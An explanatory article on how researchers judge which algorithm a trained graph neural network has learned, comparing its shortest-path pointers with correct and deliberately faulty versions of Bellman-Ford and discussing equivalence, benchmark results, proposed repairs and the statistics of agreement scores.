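# Judging which algorithm a neural network has learned by comparing its outputs with those of correct and faulty versions

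## What does it mean to say that a network has learned a particular algorithm?

Neural algorithmic reasoning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train neural networks to carry out textbook procedures, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route across a map. Scoring such a network is easy, because an ordinary program can compute the right answers. Finding out how the network reaches its answers is much harder, because nobody writes the steps into it. Training adjusts many numerical weights until most of the outputs are right, and the weights do not read like a program.

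One way to find out which algorithm a network has learned is to run the network and the correct procedure, called the reference algorithm, on the same inputs and count how often their final answers match. Researchers do the same with faulty variants, each of which is the reference algorithm with one deliberate defect. The share of matching answers is called the agreement. The network most resembles the candidate with the highest agreement, at least in its outputs. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) made this comparison in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* for a network trained on the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths. What a match can prove depends on what "the same algorithm" means, which cognitive scientists were already debating in the 1970s.

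### Functions and algorithms

A function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a series of steps that gets from the input to the output. Take the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and sort it by insertion sort, which picks up the items one at a time and slots each into its place among those before it. The list goes through these states:

5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

Bubble sort works differently. It sweeps along the list, swaps any two neighbours that stand in the wrong order, and sweeps again until nothing moves. After each sweep the list reads:

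5 2 4 3 1 → 2 4 3 1 5 → 2 3 1 4 5 → 2 1 3 4 5 → 1 2 3 4 5

A sequence of intermediate states like these is called a trace. The two traces differ, but both methods end with the same list, whatever numbers they are given. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which method was used. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) make the same point with two other sorting methods, Quicksort and Mergesort, and conclude that similar output is necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

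As with sorting, any function that one algorithm computes can be computed by indefinitely many others, as David Buller argues in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. He discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might compute (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, or it might compute the same product and then add 2n − n. No input can distinguish these two hypotheses, because they give the same output for every n. A cruder hypothesis, that the computer returns whatever number it receives, fits the first five observations but fails on the sixth, where the product is no longer zero. The number 6 is a discriminating input, one on which two candidates give different outputs. More testing helps only when the candidates compute different functions and the tester has not yet tried such an input.

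### Weak and strong equivalence

The standard terms, weak and strong equivalence, come from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who wanted to know when a computer program counts as an explanation of human thinking. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same functional architecture (Dawson, *Mind Body World*, 2013).

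A system's functional architecture is the set of basic operations it can perform without breaking them into smaller ones. Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980) describes it as the fixed capacities of a mind, separate from the algorithms the mind uses on a particular occasion. The architecture limits which algorithms a system can run directly. Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) gives the example of looking up a symbol in a table. A machine that can fetch a symbol by its address needs roughly the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, which stores everything on one long tape, can imitate the procedure, but the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the number of entries.

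Comparing outputs tests weak equivalence, and only on the inputs tried. Disagreement can also count against strong equivalence, because two systems that follow the same steps must give the same answers. Nearly all trained networks make some mistakes, so they are not even weakly equivalent to the reference algorithm. For these networks, agreement measures how close two functions are. If a faulty variant's outputs agree closely with the network's, the variant is a good guess about the function the network computes, but inferring that the network also follows the variant's steps requires more evidence.

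Cognitive scientists have looked for that evidence in intermediate states, relative complexity and errors, the three sources Dawson lists. For intermediate states, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded people thinking aloud as they solved the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. A program of only 14 rules accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the steps in one person's record. Relative complexity is how the amount of work changes with the input. For example, the work insertion sort does depends on the values in the list in a way that merge sort's does not. Pylyshyn treats a match in such profiles as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. For errors, he points to BUGGY, a model of how children subtract. Its makers worked entirely from wrong answers and found detailed rules behind mistakes that had seemed random and careless. Comparing a network's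 outputs with those of faulty versions of an algorithm applies much the same idea.

Full strong equivalence may be too strict a requirement. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) call it "hard" equivalence and set it aside when comparing brains with computers, because the two do not share an architecture. The same objection applies to networks, whose basic operations are multiplications, additions and maxima over long lists of numbers, whereas the textbook's Bellman-Ford adds and compares single distances. If the architectures had to match, we could rule out without any experiment that a network had learned Bellman-Ford. Buller's version of strong equivalence is more useful here because it concerns states. Each intermediate state of one procedure must correspond to exactly one state of the other, and the transitions must correspond too. A network's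 faithfulness is how closely its internal computation follows the reference algorithm in this way.

### The Bellman-Ford algorithm

Bellman-Ford takes a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each edge has a weight, like the length of a road, and one node is the source. For every other node, the algorithm returns a predecessor pointer, which names the previous node on the shortest path from the source. Following the pointers from a node back to the source recovers the whole path.

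While it runs, the algorithm keeps a distance d(v) for each node v, the length of the best path found so far. The source starts at 0 and every other node at infinity. In each round, every node applies the update

d(v) = min over neighbours u of d(u) + w(u,v)

where w(u,v) is the weight of the edge from u to v. The node's old distance also counts as a candidate, so distances never rise. If a neighbour offers a shorter route, the node takes the new distance and moves its pointer to that neighbour. The algorithm stops after a round in which nothing changes.

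Suppose there are five nodes, with S as the source, and six one-way roads: S to A (length 4), S to B (1), B to A (2), A to C (1), B to C (5) and C to D (3). Each round uses the distances from the round before.

| After round | S | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4, from S | 1, from S | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3, from B | 1, from S | 5, from A | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 3, from B | 1, from S | 4, from A | 8, from C |
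| 4 | 0 | 3, from B | 1, from S | 4, from A | 7, from C |

At first, the shortest known path to A is the direct one, with length 4. In round 2 it is replaced by the path through B, which has length 1 + 2 = 3. This shortens the path to C in round 3 and the path to D in round 4. A fifth round changes nothing. The shortest path to D runs through B, A and C and has length 7.

The pointers reach their final values before the distances do. C already points to A after round 2, when its distance is still wrong. Doubling the length of every road would double all the distances but change none of the pointers, a symmetry that Mirjanić and colleagues use to study what happens inside their network. A network could therefore have quite inaccurate distances and still return perfect pointers, as long as it ranks the options correctly.

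Shortest-path algorithms, like the two sorting methods, can reach the same output through different steps. Dijkstra's algorithm settles one node at a time, nearest first, and returns the same pointers on this graph, but in its trace C's distance falls directly from 6 to 4 and is never 5.

### Why a graph neural network suits the task

A graph neural network keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each node and updates it repeatedly from the vectors of the node's neighbours. One round of updating has the form

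z(v) ← φ( z(v), ⊕ over neighbours u of ψ(z(v), z(u), w(u,v)) )

Here ψ computes a message from each neighbour, ⊕ merges the messages into one, and φ combines the result with the node's old vector. Training shapes ψ and φ, which are usually small networks themselves. Bellman-Ford fits this form. Its message is d(u) + w(u,v), it merges messages by taking the minimum, and it then keeps the smaller of that minimum and the old distance. Many graph networks merge by taking the maximum instead, but flipping the signs before and after gives the minimum. If A receives 4 and 3, the larger of −4 and −3 is −3, and flipping the sign back gives 3. Mirjanić and colleagues removed every non-linear operation from their network except the maximum, and the network could still express Bellman-Ford.

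A plain network with no graph structure could also express it, but would have more to learn. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, point out that a plain network has to learn the algorithm's entire loop, while a graph network gets the loop from its own repeated rounds and needs to learn only the update. They call this fit algorithmic alignment and measure it as follows. Suppose a network has n modules and would simulate the algorithm if each module computed a certain simple function. If the hardest of these functions takes C training examples to learn to a given accuracy, the network aligns with the algorithm at any value M that is at least n × C. A small M means a good fit. Xu and colleagues proved that about M examples are enough to learn the whole task, under simplifying assumptions that include training the modules one after another with correct labels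 for each.

Their experiments, which trained whole networks at once, showed the same pattern. On a dynamic programming task, only graph networks with enough rounds did well on unseen cases. Dynamic programming methods, which include Bellman-Ford, build a solution out of solutions to smaller problems. Dudzik and Veličković (2022) work out the connection between these methods and graph networks more generally in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*.

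This literature uses "alignment" in two senses. Algorithmic alignment is a fit between an architecture and a type of algorithm, and it exists before training. When Mirjanić and colleagues ask how closely their model is "aligned" with Bellman-Ford, they mean how closely one trained network resembles one procedure. Good algorithmic alignment makes that resemblance easier to achieve but is poor evidence that training achieved it. For example, the same architecture would also suit a faulty Bellman-Ford that uses only the weight of the last edge, w(u,v), and ignores the distance already travelled. The faulty version also sends messages, merges them and updates, and its message is even simpler to learn.

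### Training on inputs, outputs and hints

Researchers usually build these systems in three parts, a design called encode-process-decode. An encoder turns the input into vectors, a graph network (the processor) updates the vectors once for each step of the algorithm, and a decoder turns them into predictions. The 2024 thesis *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* lists this design as one of the field's three principles, along with algorithmic alignment and step-wise supervision.

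Step-wise supervision means that the training data contain the reference algorithm's intermediate states as well as its inputs and outputs. The network has to predict these states, called hints, as it goes. For the five-node graph above, the hints would be the rows of the table. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, justify using hints on the grounds that a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the algorithm behind them. In their set-up, each step takes the previous step's hints as input. During training these are the true hints half the time, and in testing they are always the network's own predictions. Whether the network relies on the hints to reach its answer is a separate question that experiments have to settle.

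The benchmark's data set, CLRS-30, is named after the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković and colleagues began with 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30 algorithms. Twelve, including Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's, work on graphs, and four are sorting methods. The rest cover searching, strings, geometry, scheduling and a few other kinds of problem. The researchers left out tasks with numerical answers because scores would depend on how a network represents numbers. They included Bellman-Ford because its answer can consist of pointers alone, and the distances appear only as hints, which are not scored.

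The hints, which serve as the "correct" trace, do not always follow the textbook's steps either. The textbook's insertion sort moves backwards through the list to find the right slot, but a graph network can examine all positions at once, so the benchmark leaves that search out of the hints.

Training uses 1,000 examples per algorithm, with 16 nodes each. The main test uses out-of-distribution inputs, which have 64 nodes and are therefore larger than any seen in training. In sorting, the choice of steps can matter a lot even when the right answers are identical. One of the 2022 baselines, a pointer graph network, scored 44% on the larger lists after training on insertion sort and 6% after training on bubble sort. Bellman-Ford was among the easier tasks. A standard message-passing network got 99.5% of pointers right on graphs of the size it had trained on and 92.0% on the larger ones.

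## What did comparison with faulty versions show for Bellman-Ford?

Mirjanić and colleagues compared their network with faulty variants of Bellman-Ford as part of a wider study of the network's internal vectors. The study started as Mirjanić's master's project at Cambridge, came out in July 2023 and later appeared in the proceedings of the second Learning on Graphs Conference. On graphs as dense as those it had trained on, the network got about 93% of the pointers right. The researchers used the faulty variants to investigate what kind of procedure would get the other 7% wrong.

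### The simplified network

Mirjanić and colleagues started from the pointer graph network, one of the baselines in the CLRS benchmark. It passes messages only along edges that appear in the input or in the hints, and it combines them by taking the maximum. Veličković and colleagues had also tried a similar network that added the messages up, but it did worse on every task. Mirjanić and colleagues removed ReLUs, non-linear operations that turn negative numbers into zero, and called the result LinearPGN. It has a vector of 128 numbers for each node, and these vectors are easier to study than the original network's.

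They chose Bellman-Ford largely for convenience. Training on it is fast and needs little memory because the number of rounds never exceeds the number of nodes. Each pair of nodes in the random graphs was equally likely to be joined by an edge, and weights were between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning no edge. As is usual on this benchmark, the network received the correct number of rounds for each graph even in testing, so it didn't have to determine when to stop.

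### Three faulty variants

In Bellman-Ford, each node v chooses the neighbour u with the smallest value of d(u) + w(u,v). Each faulty version changes this sum in one way and represents a different guess about what the network has learned.

| Procedure | What node v minimises | Guess about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | d(u) + w(u,v) | It learned the algorithm |
| Greedy-Ford | w(u,v) | It looks only at the last edge |
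| Decay-Ford | c·d(u) + w(u,v), with c below 1 | Its stored distances shrink |
| Noisy-Ford | d(u) + w(u,v) + noise | It has the right rule but imprecise values |

The network's outputs were closest to those of the correct algorithm and close to those of every other candidate except Greedy-Ford. The Greedy-Ford result is the most informative, because a network that ignored the distance already travelled would have matched Greedy-Ford well. The order of the other three is harder to interpret. A network that ran Bellman-Ford with random errors would also match the correct outputs more often than Noisy-Ford's, because its errors would fall in different places from Noisy-Ford's.

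A small example with made-up numbers shows why Greedy-Ford is much easier to rule out than Decay-Ford. Suppose a node v has two neighbours. The first, u1, is 0.60 from the source and has an edge of length 0.30 to v. The second, u2, is 0.25 from the source and has an edge of length 0.62 to v.

| Procedure | Through u1 | Through u2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 0.90 | 0.87 | u2 |
| Greedy-Ford | 0.30 | 0.62 | u1 |
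| Decay-Ford, c = 0.9 | 0.840 | 0.845 | u1 |

Both variants get this input wrong, so it distinguishes each of them from the correct algorithm but not from each other. If u2 is moved closer to the source, to 0.20, and its edge is shortened to 0.60, the correct totals become 0.90 for u1 and 0.80 for u2. Greedy-Ford still picks u1 because its edge is shorter, at 0.30 compared with 0.60. Decay-Ford compares 0.84 with 0.78 and correctly picks u2.

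Let D be how much farther u1 is from the source than u2, and let W be how much shorter u1's last edge is than u2's. Bellman-Ford picks u2 whenever W is less than D. Greedy-Ford gets this wrong for every W between 0 and D, while Decay-Ford gets it wrong only when W is between cD and D. With c = 0.9, that is the top tenth of the range. In the first example, D is 0.35 and W is 0.32, just above the cut-off cD of 0.315. In the second, D is 0.40 and W is 0.30, well below the cut-off of 0.36.

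Decay-Ford therefore errs mainly at near ties, where the best and second-best options differ by very little. The shrinking builds up over a long path, so three edges of length a, b and e count as 0.81a + 0.9b + e. Noisy-Ford also errs mainly at near ties. If each total carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, Noisy-Ford picks the wrong neighbour about 14% of the time in the first example and about once in 5,000 tries in the second. On most choices in a random graph, then, three of the four candidates give the same pointer. Only Greedy-Ford makes mistakes even when one route is clearly shorter.

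### Evidence from inside the network

The rest of the study gives some independent support for rejecting Greedy-Ford. Mirjanić and colleagues looked at changes to a graph that leave Bellman-Ford's choices alone. Besides scaling all the weights, they used reweighting, which gives each node u an arbitrary number h(u) and replaces each weight with

w(u,v) + h(u) − h(v)

The added numbers cancel along any path except at its two ends, so every path from the source to v changes in length by the same amount. Bellman-Ford therefore makes the same choices in every round.

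Greedy-Ford does not have this symmetry. If h(u1) is 0.40 and every other h is 0 in the second example above, the distance to u1 falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and the edge from u1 to v grows from 0.30 to 0.70. The totals are still 0.90 and 0.80, but Greedy-Ford now compares edges of 0.70 and 0.60 and switches to u2.

The researchers took several random graphs, made many reweighted copies of each and plotted the network's internal vectors. The copies of each graph formed a clearly separate cluster. This clustering fits a network that adds up distances and would be surprising in one that ranked routes by the last edge alone. It is weaker evidence about the steps the network follows, because reweighted copies of a graph share their final pointers as well as their intermediate ones, so the clusters could reflect the answer as easily as the procedure.

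The vectors also varied mainly along a few directions. Three of the 128 possible directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation between the vectors at different steps, compared with 2.3% if the variation had been spread evenly. To test whether the main directions of variation within a cluster mattered to the computation, the researchers changed the vectors along them. Adding random noise along these directions cut accuracy from 93.6% to 88.6%, while adding it along random directions left accuracy at 93.2%. Removing all variation along the main directions cut accuracy to 63.5%. The network therefore used these directions, even though graphs in a cluster have the same correct pointers.

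The researchers also forced the network to run for fewer or more rounds than Bellman-Ford needs. Stopping early hurt accuracy badly, which they took as a sign that the network processes each new node in the same round as Bellman-Ford does. But in a network built this way, information travels only one edge per round, so it cannot get from the source to a node three edges away before round three, whichever rule the nodes apply. Stopping early would therefore hurt Greedy-Ford's accuracy too.

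Running the network for too long also hurt, though less. This clearly differs from Bellman-Ford, where extra rounds change nothing. The network's internal vectors had mostly settled by about the fifth step, but not into a quite stable state.

### Right pointers that turned wrong

The agreement score counts only final pointers, so it cannot show whether a wrong pointer was right at an earlier step. Mirjanić and colleagues followed the pointers from step to step and found that nearly all the wrong ones had been right earlier. Only about 1% of nodes never had the right pointer.

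The researchers contrasted this with true Bellman-Ford, which they said never changes a correct output. That is true once a node's distance is final, because the algorithm changes a pointer only when it finds a strictly shorter route, and none remains. But a pointer can be correct before the distance is, as can happen in a five-node graph with source S and edges S to X (0.1), S to P (0.9), X to Q (0.1), Q to P (0.1), Q to V (0.5) and P to V (0.1).

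| After round | X | Q | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, from S | ∞ | 0.9, from S | ∞ |
| 2 | 0.1, from S | 0.2, from X | 0.9, from S | 1.0, from P |
| 3 | 0.1, from S | 0.2, from X | 0.3, from Q | 0.7, from Q |
| 4 | 0.1, from S | 0.2, from X | 0.3, from Q | 0.4, from P |

The shortest path to V runs through X, Q and P, so V's correct pointer is P. V already points to P after round 2, but only because the route using the long direct edge to P is the first to reach V. In round 3, V switches to Q because the route through Q is shorter. By then P also has a shorter route through Q, so V switches back to P in round 4. Correct Bellman-Ford has therefore changed a correct pointer to a wrong one and back. The table is the same if the edges can be travelled in both directions.

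This can happen only in a run of at least four rounds. If V's correct predecessor is the source, V's distance is final as soon as V points to it. Otherwise V can point to its correct predecessor in round 2 at the earliest, leave it in round 3 and return in round 4. The researchers' remark therefore holds for graphs on which the algorithm finishes in fewer than four rounds.

For longer runs, "right earlier, wrong at the end" covers two failures. In one, the network has the correct distance and pointer and then replaces them with wrong ones. In the other, it follows Bellman-Ford through round 3 of this example but misses the last update, so V ends up pointing to Q. Counting only changes made after the true distance has become final would separate the two.

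### Near ties

The wrong pointers clustered in two places, the first of which was near ties. In an appendix, Mirjanić and colleagues follow one run on a ten-node graph, using a larger network, Triplet-GMPNN, instead of LinearPGN. After four rounds, every node except node 3 had been reached and had the right pointer. In the fifth round, three of those pointers became wrong.

| Node | Correct pointer | Pointer after round 5 | Predicted distances of the two routes | Difference |
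|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.69 and 1.60 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 1.41 and 1.45 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 1.79 and 1.71 | 0.08 |

In each case the two routes differ by less than 6%. The researchers report the same pattern in all the Bellman-Ford mistakes they looked at. The benchmark breaks exact ties in favor of the node that comes first in the numbering, but in near ties the correct answer depends on small differences between large numbers.

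Decay-Ford and Noisy-Ford would both get near ties wrong, so these mistakes are not evidence for one over the other. All the distances in the three examples are also above 1, where the second group of errors lies.

### Long distances

LinearPGN's error rate rose steadily as a node's predicted distance from the source went from 0.75 to 1.5, and beyond 1.5 every pointer was wrong. Such distances were rare in training. In graphs where each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of an edge, Mirjanić and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.15. When they lowered the chance to 25%, there were fewer shortcuts and the average rose to 1.1.

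On these sparser graphs the network's accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. The drop could have come from the larger distances, the smaller number of edges or the extra rounds needed. To test the distances alone, the researchers scaled down all the weights to bring the distances back to their usual range, which left the correct pointers, the edges and the number of rounds unchanged. Accuracy returned to its earlier level, so the larger distances had caused the drop.

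The network improved when the edge weights were scaled down, but none of the three faulty variants would. If every weight is halved, Greedy-Ford compares halved edge weights and Decay-Ford compares halved totals, so both return the same pointers as before, including the wrong ones. Noisy-Ford does worse if its noise stays the same size, because the gaps between routes have also halved.

A variant that records every distance above 1 as exactly 1 could explain the improvement. Suppose u1 is 1.30 from the source with an edge of 0.20 to v, and u2 is 1.05 from the source with an edge of 0.40 to v. The correct totals are 1.50 and 1.45, so u2 is the right choice. The capped version computes 1.20 and 1.40 and picks u1. If all the weights are halved, no stored distance exceeds 1, so the capped version compares 0.75 with 0.725 and correctly picks u2. Decay-Ford with c = 0.9 picks u2 in both cases.

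This capped version is only an illustration, and the network may well fail in a less regular way. But the candidates included nothing like it. The comparison could show which of four procedures the network most resembled, and none of the three faulty ones had the network's clearest weakness. The researchers found that weakness by sorting the errors by distance and then changing the inputs.

### Two attempted repairs

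Mirjanić and colleagues proposed one repair for each group of errors. They attributed the errors in near ties to the maximum. A network learns by passing corrections backwards from its errors to its weights, and a maximum passes them only through the largest message. If two routes are almost equal, the choice between them is close to random, and training then adjusts only the chosen route, even though the other might have been better.

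Their replacement is softmax aggregation, a weighted average in which larger messages get much more weight:

merged message = Σ over neighbours j of s(j)·m(j), where s(j) = exp(m(j)/T) / Σ over k of exp(m(k)/T)

The temperature T sets how strongly the merged value favors the largest message. When T is near 0, the result is almost the maximum, and when T is very high, it is a plain average. The researchers used 0.01. For the first pair of routes above, with totals of 0.87 and 0.90, the messages are −0.87 and −0.90. At this temperature the first message gets 95% of the weight and the second gets 5%, so the merged value is about −0.871, very close to the maximum of −0.87. With T = 1 the split would be 51 to 49.

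Processor decay, the repair for long distances, multiplies the network's vectors by 0.9 after every round, so that values slightly outside the familiar range fall back into it. It resembles Decay-Ford in name and form, but Decay-Ford is a guess about what an unmodified network does, while processor decay is part of the network from the start. Training can therefore adjust the other weights to make up for it.

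The results on the sparser graphs were not what the researchers expected. Softmax, meant for near ties, raised accuracy there from 87% to 96.5%, while decay, meant for long distances, left the long distances wrong. Almost every node with a predicted distance under 1 had the right pointer, and almost every node above 1.2 had a wrong one, so a user can judge from the predicted distance which pointers to trust. Either the two weaknesses share a cause or softmax helps for a reason the researchers did not have in mind.

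They then tested both repairs on all 30 algorithms of the benchmark, using Triplet-GMPNN, the strongest network available at the time. A few of the results, averaged over five training runs, show how mixed the picture was:

| Algorithm | Unmodified | Softmax | Decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 98.7% | 98.8% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Dijkstra | 96.5% | 98.0% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| Floyd-Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 8.6% | 25.8% | 18.9% | 32.5% |
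| Insertion sort | 69.4% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| Heapsort | 42.8% | 40.2% | 28.1% | 16.3% |

The low Bellman-Ford average for decay alone may be due to one failed run. Its standard deviation is 31.5 points, and four ordinary runs near 98.6% plus one failed run near 28% would give this average and spread. In a separate test with three runs, the network scored 98.8% with the same amount of decay. The repairs therefore made almost no difference to Bellman-Ford on this stronger network, which had few errors left to fix. Floyd-Warshall gained the most, though its accuracy stayed low.

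The totals do not show that either repair helps in general, though some of the individual gains may well be real. Mirjanić and colleagues found that one of the three modified versions was best on 19 of the 30 algorithms, which they describe as a majority of tasks. If all four versions were equally good, a modified one would be best on about 22 or 23 by chance. In a simpler message-passing network, a modified version was best on 22. Softmax alone beat the unmodified network on 15 algorithms, and decay alone, which the researchers call "situational", did so on 10.

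Softmax also has a limit that matters for larger graphs. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on any one item must shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. With n items, a gap of δ between the highest and lowest scores, and a temperature of T, no item can get a weight above exp(δ/T)/n.

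If one route is shortest and all the others are 0.05 longer, then at a temperature of 0.01 the shortest route gets 91% of the weight among 16 routes, 70% among 64 and 13% among 1,024. A network that has learned to concentrate weight on the best route in small graphs will therefore spread it over many routes in large ones. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items. It succeeded 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 94.3% with 64 and 53.8% with 1,024. Adjusting the temperature to each input raised the last figure only to 57.7%.

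More recent work tries to rule out the faulty variants during training instead of detecting them afterwards. According to *MINAR* (2026), *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) showed that a network which merges messages by taking the minimum must implement Bellman-Ford if it trains on a small, carefully chosen set of graphs with a penalty that keeps most of the network's weights at zero. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for graphs of any size. Its training set for K rounds of the algorithm includes K + 1 simple paths, in which at most one edge has a positive weight and the others have weight 0.

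## How much can an agreement score say about which candidate is nearer?

Mirjanić and colleagues found that their network was closest to correct Bellman-Ford, but also close to two of the three faulty variants. How much this ranking means depends on how often the candidates' answers differ from each other.

Let N be the network and A a candidate. The agreement of N with A is the probability that they give the same output on an input x taken at random from a stated distribution:

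agree(N, A) = P( N(x) = A(x) )

For pointers, x consists of a graph and one of its nodes, and N(x) is the network's pointer at that node. Disagreement is 1 minus agreement. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes disagreement as a particularly popular measure of how similarly two models behave, and lists "churn" and "jitter" among its other names.

The definition includes the input distribution because the same network can score very differently on different inputs. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained 23 networks on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a source one layer at a time. Six of them failed on long chains of tightly connected clusters, where they marked between 22% and 92% of the nodes as reached too early, even though they had reproduced every intermediate state of the algorithm on all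 6,000 training graphs.

### Only discriminating inputs count

Let B be a second candidate, and let d be the probability that A and B give different outputs. Wherever A and B coincide, N matches both or neither, so these inputs add the same amount to both agreements. The gap between the agreements comes entirely from the discriminating inputs:

agree(N, A) − agree(N, B) = P(N = A and A ≠ B) − P(N = B and A ≠ B)

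Each probability on the right is between 0 and d, so the gap is at most d in either direction. If two candidates give different pointers at 4% of nodes, their agreement scores with a network can differ by at most 4 percentage points, even if the network runs one of them exactly.

In this example, A is the correct algorithm and B is a faulty variant that differs from it at 4% of nodes. At those nodes, N matches A 70% of the time, B 20% of the time and neither 10% of the time. Overall, N gets 93% of the pointers right.

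| | All nodes | N matches A | N matches B | N matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 96% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 5.8% |
| A and B differ | 4% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 6.2% |

B describes the network less well than its 91% agreement suggests, because it reproduces only 0.8 of N's 7 percentage points of error. B also makes 2.8 points of errors at nodes where N is right. The difference between 2.8 and 0.8 is the 2 points by which B trails A. In general, a faulty variant agrees with the network more often than the correct algorithm does only if it reproduces more of the network's errors than it adds where the network is right.

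B could hardly have scored much lower than 91%. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the disagreement between two models is at least the difference between their error rates and at most their sum. With error rates of 7% and 4%, N and B must agree on between 89% and 97% of nodes, however the network computes its answers. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.93 × 0.96 = 89.3% of nodes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of inputs by chance. One way to correct for chance agreement is to use a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

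The overlap at the discriminating nodes is also weak evidence for B. N is wrong at 30% of the nodes where B is wrong and at only 6% of the others, so the two tend to fail at the same nodes, but those nodes may simply be hard. For example, a near tie between two routes has only one plausible wrong answer, so any network that errs there will probably match any variant that errs there.

### Why a noisy copy looks closest to the truth

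Noisy-Ford, the variant that adds random noise to the distances, would be expected to lose to correct Bellman-Ford even if the network really were a noisy version of the algorithm. Take a node with two possible predecessors, and suppose noise makes the network choose the wrong one with probability p, which is less than one half. The network matches A with probability 1 − p. A second noisy copy, with the same p but independent noise, matches the network if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is

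(1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

The network's agreement with A is higher by p(1 − 2p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1/2. With p = 7%, the network agrees with the correct algorithm 93% of the time and with the other noisy copy 87% of the time, although the two copies work the same way.

As long as the correct option is the network's most likely choice, no independent noisy variant has a higher expected agreement with the network than the correct algorithm does. This holds for any amount of noise and any number of options. Let q(i) be the probability that the network picks option i, and r(i) the probability that the noisy variant does. They match with probability Σ q(i)·r(i). This is a weighted average of the q(i), so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the probability that the network matches the correct algorithm.

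A trained network normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same graph, so "noise" here means small errors in its stored values that vary irregularly from one graph to the next.

The size of the gap depends on which nodes the noise affects. If the network guesses at random between two routes at 14% of nodes and is always right at the rest, it again gets 93% of the pointers right. A second copy that guesses at the same nodes matches it at half of them and at all the others, which is also 93%, so the gap disappears. Since noise mostly affects near ties, a real noisy network would probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so neither a large gap nor a small one rules out noise.

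A better test is to plot the error rate against the margin, which is the difference in length between the best route and the second best. With the same noise as before, a standard deviation of 0.02 on each total, the probability of choosing the wrong one of two routes is:

| Margin | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 24% |
| 0.03 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 0.02% |

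At a near tie, noise should also be as likely to make the network wrongly prefer a short last edge as a long one. Decay-Ford shrinks the distance already travelled, so if the stored distances are otherwise correct, its mistakes always favor the neighbour that is farther from the source and has the shorter last edge. A network whose mistakes were evenly split between favoring short and long last edges would fit noise much better than decay, however closely it agreed with either variant.

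Mirjanić and colleagues plotted the error rate against distance from the source, but not against the margin. They found near ties among the mistakes, but to get an error rate they would also have to count the near ties that the network got right. Short and long distances should have separate curves, because long distances also caused errors. If errors at long distances stayed common even when one route was clearly shorter, noise of a fixed size could not explain them.

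The network's scores for the different neighbours would add information that its final choices leave out. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes that, in general, a tiny change in scores can flip an answer near a decision boundary, while a large change is needed elsewhere. Two systems can therefore disagree on a pointer even though they rate the two routes almost identically.

### How many inputs are enough?

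An agreement score measured on a test set is only an estimate, so even perfect agreement leaves some doubt. If the true disagreement rate is r, the probability of seeing no disagreements in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n (since ln 20 ≈ 3). After 1,000 such trials without a disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

The limit is much looser for small samples. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained 23 networks under a rule that stops corrections from passing back to earlier steps of the algorithm. None failed on the long chains, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 12%. The 3/n shortcut gives 13%.

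The best way to compare two candidates is to run both on the same inputs and look only at the cases where their outputs differ. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 nodes would contain about 40 such discriminating nodes. N would match A at 28 of them, B at 8 and neither at 4. McNemar's test ignores the 4 and gives the probability that 36 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 8, which is about 1 in 840 (p = 0.001). If we treated 93% and 91% as results from two separate samples of 1,000, the p-value would be about 0.10, and we might wrongly conclude that the difference was too small to matter.

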